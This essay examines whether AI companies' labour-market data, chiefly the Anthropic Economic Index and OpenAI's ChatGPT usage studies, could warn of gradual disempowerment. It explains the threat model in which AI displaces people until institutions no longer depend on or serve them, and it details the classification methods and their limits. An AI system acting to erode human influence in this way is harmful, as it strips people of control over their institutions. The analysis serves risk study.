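# AI Companies' Economic Tracking as a Partial Response to Structural AI Risk

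## Gradual disempowerment and the companies' economic programs

Since 2025, two of the largest AI developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), have published research on how people use their models for work and how that use may affect jobs. Both companies have usage records that no statistical office has, and both employ economists to study them. They say they want to help governments, firms and workers prepare for changes in the labor market.

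Some AI safety researchers worry about a slower and larger change called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI gradually replaces people in them, without a sudden takeover. Jobs matter a great deal to this worry because work is one of the main ways people make themselves necessary to others. But people could in principle keep their jobs and still lose influence. How much warning the companies' data could provide depends on what form the loss takes.

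### Structural AI risk

Gradual disempowerment is a form of structural AI risk, the risk of harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions rather than from a single accident, misuse or misaligned system. The idea goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on the website Lawfare in 2019. The article argues that most analysts at the time looked only at the last step before the harm, because they sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system to cause harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Its example is the First World War. Europe's railways ran as their builders intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still dispute, this pressure helped turn a crisis into a general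 war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a rough test: a risk is structural if it would have stayed about the same had one person behaved better, such as a more careful engineer or a less malicious user. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Apparent accidents can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe already counted labor displacement among the structural mechanisms, for the case where AI makes it steadily more attractive to replace workers with capital.

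Structural harms are hard to separate from other harms, because most real harms mix bad intent, incompetence and bad incentives, and nobody has a rule for deciding when the incentives are the main cause. The idea is still useful for warning, because it shows that a harm may produce no incident to report. Every model could pass its safety tests and every user could behave well while the incentives make harm more likely. Evidence of the change would have to come from aggregate data about how institutions use AI and how much they still need people, which is roughly the kind of data that the companies' economists collect.

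### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned this general concern into a specific argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They first posted the paper in January 2025, and ICML, a major machine-learning conference, accepted it as a position paper that year.

The argument starts from two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One is explicit control, as when voters dismiss a government or customers stop buying a product. The other is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work and cooperation. This can happen without anyone designing or noticing it. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to keep its population healthy and educated even in years without an election. A firm that needs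 skilled staff must treat them well enough that they stay.

AI labor removes institutions' dependence on people. Once a system can do a piece of work more cheaply than a person, each firm or agency has a reason to switch, and those that don't lose ground to competitors. The institution may run better than before, but it needs people less and so has less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. People's explicit control over institutions weakens too. Customers without income cannot influence production through what they buy, and voters who get most of their information from AI systems may find it harder to judge what their government does. AI can also worsen existing conflicts of interest, because an institution that already works against people's preferences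 in some respect can now do so more effectively.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that losses in one domain can be repaired through the others, because those who gain influence in one domain can use it to gain influence in the next. Workers who have lost their bargaining power might, for instance, vote for a government that redistributes income. But companies that grow rich on AI can use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and favorable policy then makes them richer. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk existential because they think this process could end in a permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

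Coffee is the paper's example of how wages influence what the economy produces. Firms grow, roast and sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it. Most people can pay because they earn wages, and they earn wages because somebody needs their work. If nobody needed their work, they would want coffee as much as ever, but their desire would no longer lead firms to supply it. A wage is therefore both a measure of living standards and a small monthly claim on what the economy produces, and the taxes on it give the state a financial interest in the person who earns it.

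How bad gradual disempowerment becomes depends on whether only people's share of the economy shrinks or their living conditions worsen too. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous or grow richer, but they control a shrinking share of a much larger economy that increasingly serves other ends. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and materials. The relative form is harder to notice because growth and consumption would both look healthy.

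Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030, includes scenarios that suggest how this could look in the national accounts. The labor share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits, is now about 60 percent. In the mildest scenario workers receive 59.4 percent of a $34.1 trillion economy, and in the most extreme one 45.2 percent of a $44.4 trillion economy. Their total pay is about $20 trillion in both, so nearly all of the additional output in the extreme scenario goes to the owners of capital. This falls well short of gradual disempowerment, since those owners are people too and the model leaves out politics. But it shows that total pay can hold steady while workers' position in the economy declines.

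The argument for gradual disempowerment depends heavily on the premise that AI can replace people in nearly all kinds of work, which earlier machines could not. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI with the mechanization of farming. About 250 years ago, 90 percent of Americans lived on farms. While machines did only part of the job, farmers produced more and earned more. When machines did almost all of it, people moved to factories and later to offices, so employers and states still needed them. If AI follows the same course, implicit alignment should survive. Amodei expects a different outcome because AI covers such a wide range of human cognitive abilities that it will also be good at the new jobs people would normally move into. Economists are more divided. Some of those who reviewed the model behind Anthropic's scenarios questioned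 whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

### What the companies have published since 2025

Anthropic (2025) launched the Anthropic Economic Index on February 10, 2025, with the stated purpose of "understanding AI's effects on labor markets and the economy over time". The Index sorts conversations with Claude by task, using the roughly 20,000 tasks listed in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A task is a single piece of work, such as debugging a program or drawing a patient's blood, and an occupation, such as nurse, is a bundle of tasks. Tasks are a better unit than occupations here because AI takes over some parts of a job long before others, and different jobs share some of the same parts. Designers, photographers, security screeners and radiologists, for example, all recognize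 visual patterns.

The first report covered about a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. It left out traffic from the application programming interface (API), through which other software, mostly run by businesses, uses the model without a chat window. This was a serious gap for the question of human influence, because there may be no person reading the answers in API traffic. Anthropic included some of this traffic in later reports. To find "signals" of where automation was spreading, it also planned from the start to track the balance between automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, where the user works on it with the model.

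On June 27, 2025, Anthropic (2025) added the Economic Futures Program "to support research and policy development focused on addressing AI's economic impacts". The program pays for outside research and brings economists and policymakers together to discuss proposals.

OpenAI followed on July 22 with a first economic analysis by its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and its research team. OpenAI (2025) also announced a year of joint work with the economists Jason Furman and Michael Strain "to study AI's broader effects on the labor market and productivity". The announcement focuses on benefits, such as teachers saving nearly six hours a week. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the outcome could be "greater concentration of wealth and power for the few", but gives no measure of that possibility. In September 2025, OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT at work and outside it.

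Most of the additions in 2026 came from Anthropic. Amodei's essay appeared on January 26, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In March the company announced the Anthropic Institute, which Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as a unit for social, economic and legal questions. The Institute absorbed the economists, the team that stress-tests models and the team that studies their effects on society. Anthropic said the Institute's goal was "to tell the world what we're learning about these challenges". In the more specific research agenda of May 7, Anthropic (2026) promised more detailed and more frequent data from the Index and a monthly survey of how people see AI affecting their work, and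 said it would "try to be an early warning signal for significant change and disruption."

In June Anthropic published a set of economic policy proposals and, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, committed $200 million to outside research and $150 million to a fellowship program. It released the scenario model in September and reported on changes in its own workforce in October. On November 23 it published *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* mentions long policy memos from both Anthropic and OpenAI, with ideas that include shorter working weeks and public wealth funds.

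### Who connects the data with disempowerment

None of these documents presents the tracking as a way to detect gradual disempowerment. The purposes they give are all economic, and so is the team's current mission on Anthropic's *Economics* page, which is to monitor the impact of AI on "individuals, firms, and economies".

A few questions about influence in Anthropic's May agenda come close to addressing gradual disempowerment. Anthropic asks how much influence workers have over the changes in their professions, and whether their power "can be preserved or transformed". It also asks which interfaces would promote human agency and how AI systems might come to manage teams that include people. However, these questions are among dozens of others, and Anthropic names no metric for any of them.

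Amodei's essay comes closest to connecting a company's economic program with gradual disempowerment. Amodei writes that democracy rests on the fact that the economy cannot run without the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if citizens lose that leverage. This is very nearly the argument from implicit alignment, and Amodei acknowledges that others have made it. The Economic Index appears some pages earlier in the same chapter, but as the first remedy for job displacement. Against the loss of leverage, Amodei proposes that companies stay out of political alliances, that governments tax and that philanthropists give, but does not propose better data. Amodei also fears that a small group of very rich people will end up in control of policy, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which people in general lose influence and nobody in particular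 needs to gain it.

The link between the companies' economic programs and gradual disempowerment comes from outside readers. *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, an entry in a database of open research problems, lists the Anthropic Economic Index and the gradual disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues as its two resources for measuring human disempowerment. The entry is undated and names no author, and the database is a prototype, so the listing is weak evidence that anyone relies on the Index this way. Kulveit and colleagues propose their own metrics, which go well beyond employment.

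### Four requirements of a warning system

A system that warns of a gradual loss of influence needs a relevant signal, enough lead time, honest publication and a response. In its Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) gives a similar list for the narrower problem of jobs, arguing that governments must be able to see labor market disruption as it develops, interpret it and act on it.

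A signal is relevant to gradual disempowerment if it changes when human influence changes, and it is not clear that figures on AI use do. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone has AI write all of their code, they have not necessarily lost any power that matters, and many would say they had gained some. A commenter adds the example of musical instruments, which let people do far more than they could with their voices alone. The post recommends supplementing usage figures with interviews and a direct test of human oversight, in which researchers would slip in decisions that a supervisor ought to reject and count how many are approved. A supervisor who approves everything has little influence, but employment statistics would still count them as a paid worker.

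Lead time is the interval between the signal and the damage. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the outcome it is meant to predict. Building permits, for example, tend to fall before construction workers lose their jobs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) suggests that the company could be a leading indicator for the wider economy because it adopted AI so early and so thoroughly. It is unclear whether other employers will follow the same path. The lead time also has to be long enough for institutions to respond, and Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes beyond recognition. Disempowerment makes the timing harder still because it gradually removes people's economic leverage, and once most of that is gone, they can do little in response to a warning.

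Honest publication means releasing unwelcome results as promptly as welcome ones. A finding that AI replaces workers advertises the product to employers but also invites regulation, so an outsider cannot easily guess which way a company would be tempted to shade its results. Anthropic has promised that its Institute will report candidly. In the policy framework, Anthropic goes further by asking for reporting requirements that would bind AI developers, itself included, and concedes that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story".

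Finally, somebody with the authority to act must decide beforehand what to do when the signal comes. When Anthropic launched the Index, it wrote that its data came without policy prescriptions. By June 2026 it wanted a small government unit to watch for early signals, and it had tied proposals to three levels of unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and anything above historical peaks. Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is familiar and governments measure it regularly. It also recommends watching wages, underemployment and the labor share. The framework has no trigger for a loss of influence among people who are still employed.

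## How chat logs are turned into statistics about work

Usage figures are a relevant signal only if they measure the right thing, which depends on how the companies produce them. A chat log contains the user's messages and the model's answers, but it rarely includes the user's occupation and is not sorted by task. Anthropic and OpenAI both add this information by having a language model read the conversations and choose labels from a fixed list. If the list has labels for kinds of work but none for who made the decision, the results will not show a shift of decisions from people to AI, however many conversations the company samples.

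### Clio

Anthropic labels the chats with a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) explains why the company needed it. Users tell Claude private things that employees should not read, and they send millions of messages a day, more than any team could read.

Clio first has a model write a short description of each conversation, such as its topic or the user's task. It then converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. K-means clustering, a standard algorithm, groups nearby embeddings. Claude reads a sample from each group, writes a title and summary for the group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy. Because the groups come from the conversations, Clio can find uses that nobody at Anthropic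 thought to look for. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Four safeguards protect users' privacy. The model leaves out private details when it describes a conversation, and again when it summarizes a group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the remaining summaries and removes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no group summaries containing private information in an audit of 5,000 conversations, but they offer no mathematical guarantee, because formal definitions of privacy are hard to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, challenges these protections.

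The safeguards also limit what the statistics can show about human influence. Tamkin and colleagues treat anything that would identify a specific organization as private. If a handful of ministries began leaving budget decisions to Claude, this would matter far more for human influence than a similar number of people asking for recipes, but a system that removes small groups and identifiable organizations would probably hide it.

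### From a conversation to a percentage

Anthropic needed categories for the Economic Index that it could join to official statistics on jobs and wages. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), the Index's founding paper, therefore used Clio to match conversations to O*NET tasks rather than to groups Clio created.

A baker uses a program to calculate each week's flour order from the previous week's sales. The program has started to order too much, so the baker pastes it into Claude and asks for a fix. Claude corrects a line, the baker reports a new error message, and Claude fixes that too. The conversation takes place between December 16 and 23, 2024, and is included in Anthropic's random sample of one million conversations.

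A small Claude model first answers a yes-or-no question: "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" sets a low bar, and the baker's request clears it. Claude must then find the best match among 19,530 task descriptions, too many for one prompt. Handa and colleagues had arranged them in a tree beforehand, with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and O*NET's own tasks at the bottom. At each level Claude sees only the options under the branch it has just chosen, and it must pick exactly one. The baker's conversation would probably go from information technology to debugging and end at the task of modifying software to correct errors. (When Handa and colleagues allowed up to three tasks per conversation, the overall results were similar.)

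Anthropic then counts the conversations for each task and drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, partly for privacy and partly to reduce noise. Software repair is well above both minimums. If a task belongs to several occupations, Anthropic divides the conversation equally among them, then adds the occupations up into broad groups. The baker's conversation becomes a tiny part of the 37.2 percent of usage that Handa and colleagues report for "Computer and Mathematical" occupations. A separate label records how the baker and Claude worked together, and Anthropic uses this label to calculate its automation figures.

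When a baker uses Claude to repair a program that orders flour, the published figure does not show that the work was for a bakery. Anthropic also cannot see whether the baker would otherwise have paid a programmer, or whether the program now sends its orders to the mill without anyone checking them. Whether anyone checks the orders matters for human influence, because a baker who no longer checks them has left a decision to the software. Each conversation also counts equally, so the one about flour orders has as much weight in the statistics as one that settles a hospital's staffing plan.

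### What the task counts have shown

Handa and colleagues' results are now almost two years old, but they remain the baseline for later work. Computing accounted for the largest share of usage, followed by arts, design and media with 10.3 percent. Farming, transport and other physical work hardly appeared. Usage was highest for tasks from well-paid occupations such as programming, and low for tasks from the lowest- and highest-paid occupations, such as waiters and anesthesiologists.

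Handa and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of an occupation's tasks that appear in the data. About 36 percent of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks covered, 11 percent had at least half, and 4 percent had at least three quarters. Physical therapists were at 25 percent, as people used Claude for the research and patient education in that job but not for the hands-on treatment.

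A task counts as covered once it appears in 15 of every million conversations, so coverage does not show how far AI has entered a job. A covered task may be one that thousands of workers have handed over or one that a few people tried once. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that the 36 percent had risen to 49 percent. The newer figure pools the data from all its reports, so it cannot fall: a task that has crossed the threshold stays covered even if people stop using Claude for it. Anthropic (2026) found the figure almost unchanged in data from February 2026, because nearly all the tasks in the new sample had appeared in an earlier one.

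A second series tracks the share of all usage that goes to the ten most common tasks. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) added the first sample of API traffic, so the series for businesses starts later.

| Data from | Top ten tasks, Claude.ai | Top ten tasks, API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | not sampled |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
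| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

The drop on Claude.ai in February 2026 was partly due to AI spreading to more kinds of work, but Anthropic gives several other causes. Programmers were moving from the chat site to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose traffic counts under the API. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent as more casual users signed up. Claude Code also breaks a programming job into many small requests to the model, and the classifier labels each as a separate task, so one developer's work on a single job can look like a range of activities. A change in a product's design can therefore change the statistics even if nothing in the economy has changed.

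### Continuous sampling and labels for outputs

In June 2026 Anthropic revised the method because a growing share of usage was no longer conversation. In Claude Code and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude may work for hours on one instruction.

Anthropic now samples a small share of conversations every day. Each earlier report relied on samples from a single week, but usage varies with the day of the week and the time of year. Personal use makes up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An analyst with one week of data could mistake such a spike for a trend, and Handa and colleagues' main sample came from the week before Christmas. Daily data lets analysts distinguish seasonal and weekly swings from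 lasting changes. Publication can still lag by months, however. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard still listed June 26 as its last update.

The other change is a classifier that sorts what Claude produced, which Anthropic calls the artifact, into more than 30 categories. It found an artifact in 93 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common (17 percent), followed by documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). In work conversations, documents and reports were the most common, at 20 percent. About 80 percent of marketing content was for work, while plans and translations were split almost evenly between work and private life.

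Labeling outputs helps because O*NET describes what a worker does, and one task can end in many different products. The labels also distinguish an explanation, which a person still has to act on, from a finished report that somebody could forward unread, though they don't record whether anybody did. Guidance on which applicant to hire gets the same output label as guidance on which film to watch, and only a separate label for work or personal use distinguishes the two. Anthropic combines the output labels with its AI autonomy score to estimate how much of each product Claude decided on its own.

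### OpenAI's categories

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 OpenAI study by Chatterji and colleagues, covered 1.5 million conversations and classified messages by what the user wanted. Users wanted information or advice in 49 percent of messages ("asking"), wanted ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code, in 40 percent ("doing"), and wanted neither in 11 percent ("expressing"). By mid-2025, more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year before. OpenAI has since begun publishing recurring usage data, called Signals, so that readers can follow changes over time.

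The asking category can capture reliance on AI for decisions, which task counts miss. A manager who asks ChatGPT which supplier to choose keeps the task and the job, but may still leave much of the judgment to the model. A rise in such requests could matter as much for gradual disempowerment as a rise in requests for finished work. But the category is broad enough to include someone checking the boiling point of water, and it doesn't show whether the user followed the advice.

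Unlike Anthropic's task counts, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, OpenAI, July 2026) draws on data about what users do for a living. It analyzes more than 800,000 work-related messages from the personal ChatGPT accounts of people in the United States who had stated their role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, a separate product for companies. The users fell into eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales.

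A model read each message, along with up to nine earlier ones, and matched it to the closest work activity in O*NET. Chin and Richmond then compared this activity with those that O*NET links to the user's occupation. An activity also counted as part of the occupation if its embedding was very similar to that of a listed activity (a score of at least 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). Activities that resembled the work of most occupation groups, such as writing emails, counted as generic.

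Generic work accounted for 61.5 percent of the messages. Another 21.8 percent concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8 percent concerned a different one. Among non-generic messages, 43.5 percent therefore concerned a different occupation. This share was highest in customer experience, at 77 percent, and design, at 75 percent. People working outside their own occupation most often turned to marketing and engineering tasks, such as drafting an advertisement or finding out why a website had stopped working.

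These figures depend on where one draws the line around an occupation. A cutoff stricter than 0.80 would probably have counted more messages as crossing it. The figures also lack a comparison with the years before AI, when salespeople may well have made their own posters too. But Chin and Richmond found slightly more crossing in small workspaces than in large ones among typical users (18.9 against 16.3 percent), which would fit the idea that people turn to ChatGPT when they have no specialist to ask.

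If the idea is right, a salesperson who can now analyze customer data without waiting for an analyst has gained some independence. But the salesperson no longer needs the analyst's help with this, and implicit alignment depends on that kind of need. Chin and Richmond can show that the request came from the sales department, but not whether an analyst later reviewed the result or whether the firm still employs one.

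Anthropic's data are therefore better for finding where AI use spreads, because its task labels cover nearly every occupation and, since August 2025, business software as well as chats. OpenAI's data link messages to roles for only eight groups, but they can show a change in how people divide work among themselves. The labels "asking" and "doing" give the most information about what a user wanted from the model and the least about the job. None of these schemes has a label for who made the final decision.

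### How accurate the labels are

All these figures depend on how accurately a model classifies the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew in advance, and it recovered the right categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Synthetic chats are probably easier to sort than real ones, where people change the subject or never explain what they are working on.

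Handa and colleagues checked real conversations too. Anthropic's privacy policy let them read only those on which users had sent feedback, which may not be typical. Human reviewers looked at 150 examples and accepted 95.3 percent of the labels at the top of the task tree, 91.3 percent in the middle and 86 percent at the level of single O*NET tasks. With so few examples, the true rate for single tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 91 percent.

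An error rate of 14 percent matters a great deal for coverage, though hardly at all for a large group such as computing. In a million classified conversations, about 140,000 would be under the wrong task, and 15 of those, from five accounts, are enough to mark a rarely used task as covered.

Another check by Handa and colleagues supports the same caution. They repeated the analysis with a different method, in which Clio first grouped about 2.8 million conversations and Claude then matched whole groups to O*NET tasks. The two methods agreed closely on broad occupational categories, with a correlation of at least 0.95, but the correlation fell as low as 0.70 for occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Part of the disagreement may come from the samples, which covered different dates and had different exclusion rules, but Handa and colleagues mainly blame O*NET, which lists many nearly identical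 tasks. This is a problem for a warning system, because an early change would appear in single tasks, where the labels are least reliable.

The model that labels the conversations also changes between reports. When Appel and colleagues classified their August 2025 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, 49 percent counted as automation. With the older Sonnet 3.7, 45 percent of the same conversations did. The share had risen since the previous report under both models, but comparing only the published numbers would overestimate the rise. Reclassifying the old data with each new model would solve the problem, if the company keeps that data.

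In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of January 2026, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues aimed only for "directional accuracy" in the measures Anthropic added that year, meaning that a higher score should usually go with more of the thing measured. They compared the labels with a researcher's judgment on a small set of chats and dropped classifiers that did badly. For API traffic, they had to use internal and synthetic examples. Each API record also holds only one request and one answer, with no link to earlier exchanges, so a model that reads one step of a long automated process may be unable to tell what the process is for. At OpenAI, Chin and Richmond corrected some labels by hand but gave no error rate.

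### Whose work the figures describe

Anthropic's users are not a representative sample of the workforce. Computing tasks make up roughly a third of Claude's usage, while about 4 percent of US employees work in computing occupations. Writers, programmers and students who prefer Claude to its competitors are overrepresented in the data, and people who don't use AI are absent. If a kind of work becomes more common in the data, the cause may be a change in the economy, an improvement in Claude's ability to do that work, or the arrival of a new group of customers.

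People whose conversations match an occupation's tasks do not necessarily work in that occupation. Handa and colleagues screened out conversations without an occupational task, but 23 percent of the remaining conversations were still not for work. For example, someone planning their own diet counts toward dietitians, and someone planning a holiday toward travel agents. In Anthropic's user survey, 23 percent of respondents gave management as their occupation, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other things.

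Chin and Richmond's OpenAI study gives a rough idea of how often it would be wrong to infer a user's job from the task. Guesses based only on occupation-specific messages would have missed the user's own field in more than four cases out of ten. The rate for Claude may differ, since its users and labels differ. Still, when Anthropic reports heavy use in an occupation, this is better evidence that AI can do some of that occupation's tasks than that people in that occupation are the ones using it.

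### Work that O*NET does not list

O*NET changes slowly, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot capture new tasks that AI creates, or occupations that exist only in other countries. Their method also makes such work hard to notice, because once a conversation passes the first screening, Claude must assign it to a listed task even if none fits. A new kind of work is therefore counted under the existing task that looks most similar. In OpenAI's analysis, Chin and Richmond instead mark activities that fit no occupation as outside the taxonomy, and their figures exclude specialized messages that belong to none of the eight groups, such as those about healthcare.

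Clio's original method groups requests without a preset list, so it could find new kinds of work. Anthropic uses it alongside the O*NET labels. Appel and colleagues used it to find that personalized sales emails to other businesses made up almost half a percent of API traffic. But the method only groups similar requests, and a person still has to recognize that a group is important.

Supervising AI systems probably falls between the categories. O*NET has no good description of spending the day approving or rejecting the proposals of ten agents. Claude might classify this work as software testing or project management, depending on what the agents were making. Yet the number of people who do it, and how often they overrule the agents, would be among the best available evidence on human influence. Work that no one supervises is even harder to detect. In its June report, Anthropic expects that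 AI systems may increasingly deal with each other, "perhaps in ways inscrutable to humans or simple classifiers". If one company's agent asked another's about an unpaid invoice, the current method would probably file the exchange under a clerk's task, and the task count alone would not show whether a clerk took part.

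## How delegation to AI is measured

When the baker asked Claude to repair the flour program, the conversation got two labels, one for the task and one for how the baker and Claude shared the work. Anthropic counts this exchange as automation because the baker left the repairs to Claude. This label is a rough measure of delegation, which means letting an AI system carry out a task and make some of the decisions in it.

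A warning system would need to distinguish delegated execution from delegated decisions, because the two affect human influence differently. A manager who plans every project and has AI agents carry it out keeps control of the results but needs fewer staff, which weakens implicit alignment. If the manager instead keeps the staff but lets an AI system set their priorities, the manager still depends on people but has given up some control.

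### Five patterns of use

Anthropic's classifier assigns each conversation to one of five interaction patterns. The definitions below follow Appel and colleagues, and the bakery examples are invented.

| Pattern | Class | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth | Has Claude translate a list of allergens |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Pastes in error messages until the flour program runs |
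| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works on the task together with Claude | Develops a Christmas menu with Claude, changing items and prices as they go |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks why dough rises more slowly in winter |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on finished work | Has Claude look over a loan application |

Feedback loops and task iteration can look alike, since both involve several rounds. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for an edited email and then wants it more casual, which counts as a feedback loop. If the same user then suggested a new opening and rearranged the paragraphs, the conversation would start to look like task iteration, and its classification would move from automation to augmentation.

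Anthropic's public dashboard describes the choice between augmentation and automation as whether people prefer "to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude". This is a fair description of who does the work, but it doesn't reliably show who makes the decisions. Translating a list of allergens counts as automation, even though it leaves Claude almost nothing to decide. A baker who asks Claude which of two apprentices to keep, and follows the advice, has left an important decision to Claude, but the classifier would probably label the conversation as learning or validation, which both count as augmentation.

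### The automation share since January 2025

Anthropic has published the following shares for Claude.ai. They don't add up to 100 percent, presumably because some conversations fit neither class.

| Data from | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

In February 2026 augmentation rose slightly again, which Anthropic attributes to small increases in validation and learning.

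In the August figures, automation overtook augmentation for the first time. Directive conversations rose from 27 to 39 percent of the total in about eight months, mostly replacing task iteration and learning. Appel and colleagues suggested that better models were getting more tasks right at the first attempt, or that users had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. If better models are simply taking over more tasks, the people who do those tasks risk losing their jobs, but if users are learning a skill, those who adapt best may be in greater demand and better paid.

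Later data from the chat product do not support the idea that people delegate more as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate and much less likely to give directives than newer users. But this compares different people, so early adopters may always have worked this way. The data also leave out people who tried Claude and gave up.

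Part of the August peak may also come from the change of classifier, since automation was 45 percent with the older model, the same as the published figure for November. Anthropic's conclusion from the longer series, that automation's share has risen slowly, is safer.

In August 2025, 77 percent of business use through the API was automated, compared with about half of the conversations on Claude.ai. Appel and colleagues attribute the difference to businesses using programs that send Claude a request and pass the answer on, usually with no need for further exchange.

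In March 2026, Anthropic reported that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply". The report's main text doesn't give the size of the fall or a cause. The most likely cause is the growth of Claude Code, which by then made up a large share of the sampled traffic. A programmer using Claude Code can correct it and change the plan, so Claude Code requests may look more collaborative than requests from a program that sorts invoices unattended. If so, the measured share of automation could fall without any business delegating less work to Claude.

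The same report describes two kinds of automated work whose share of API traffic had at least doubled in three months. One was sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was monitoring financial markets and proposing specific investments. Neither increase was visible in the automation share for all API traffic.

### When the mix of products changes

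Suppose that 45 percent of chat sessions and 80 percent of agent sessions are automated, and that agents account for 10 percent of all sessions. The overall automation share is then 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 80 = 48.5 percent. If agents grow to 40 percent of sessions, it becomes 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 80 = 59 percent. The overall share rises by 10.5 points even though people use each product as before.

The effect can also lower the overall automated share, as may have happened in the API data. Suppose that 80 percent of ordinary business requests and 50 percent of requests from a coding agent are automated (these figures are also invented). If the coding agent grows from 10 to 40 percent of traffic, the overall share falls from 77 to 68 percent.

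Analysts can separate the two effects by publishing a figure for each product and by calculating what the total would have been if the mix had stayed constant. But they should keep the part that comes from the mix, because when people move their work from a chat window to an agent that does most of it alone, they delegate more, even if neither product has changed. In the second example, by contrast, the lower average would only mean that a new group of requests had joined the old ones.

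The global automation share also depends on the mix of countries using Claude. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with low Claude use per person were more likely to delegate whole tasks, even after controlling for the kinds of task. Rapid growth in use in those countries could raise the share even if habits in every country stayed the same.

### The AI autonomy score

In January 2026 Anthropic added an AI autonomy score, which comes closer than earlier measures to showing who decides. It rates how much Claude decides by itself in a conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Claude assigns the rating when it answers a standard set of questions about each sampled conversation, including how difficult the task was and whether it succeeded.

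The autonomy score distinguishes cases that the five patterns group together. Translations and calculations get some of the lowest ratings because the text or the numbers largely determine the answer. Apps, games and presentations get high ratings because Claude must choose among many acceptable versions. Anthropic reports that the average autonomy score on Claude.ai rose slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, as did augmentation. More of the conversations were collaborative, but users also left more of the decisions to Claude, which the automation share alone would not have shown.

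In June 2026 Anthropic used the score to compare Claude Code with chat and Cowork. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher and scored higher for 26 of the 31 types of output compared. For scripts and snippets of code, the gap was 0.53 points.

About a third of the average gap arose because people use Claude Code for different kinds of output, and the rest because they delegated more of the work on the same kinds. This is clearest for blog posts and articles, which took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation but a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session. Claude Code users also choose Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but this does not explain the whole gap, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the mid-sized Sonnet model. The product's design therefore seems to influence how much people delegate,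 regardless of the model's capability.

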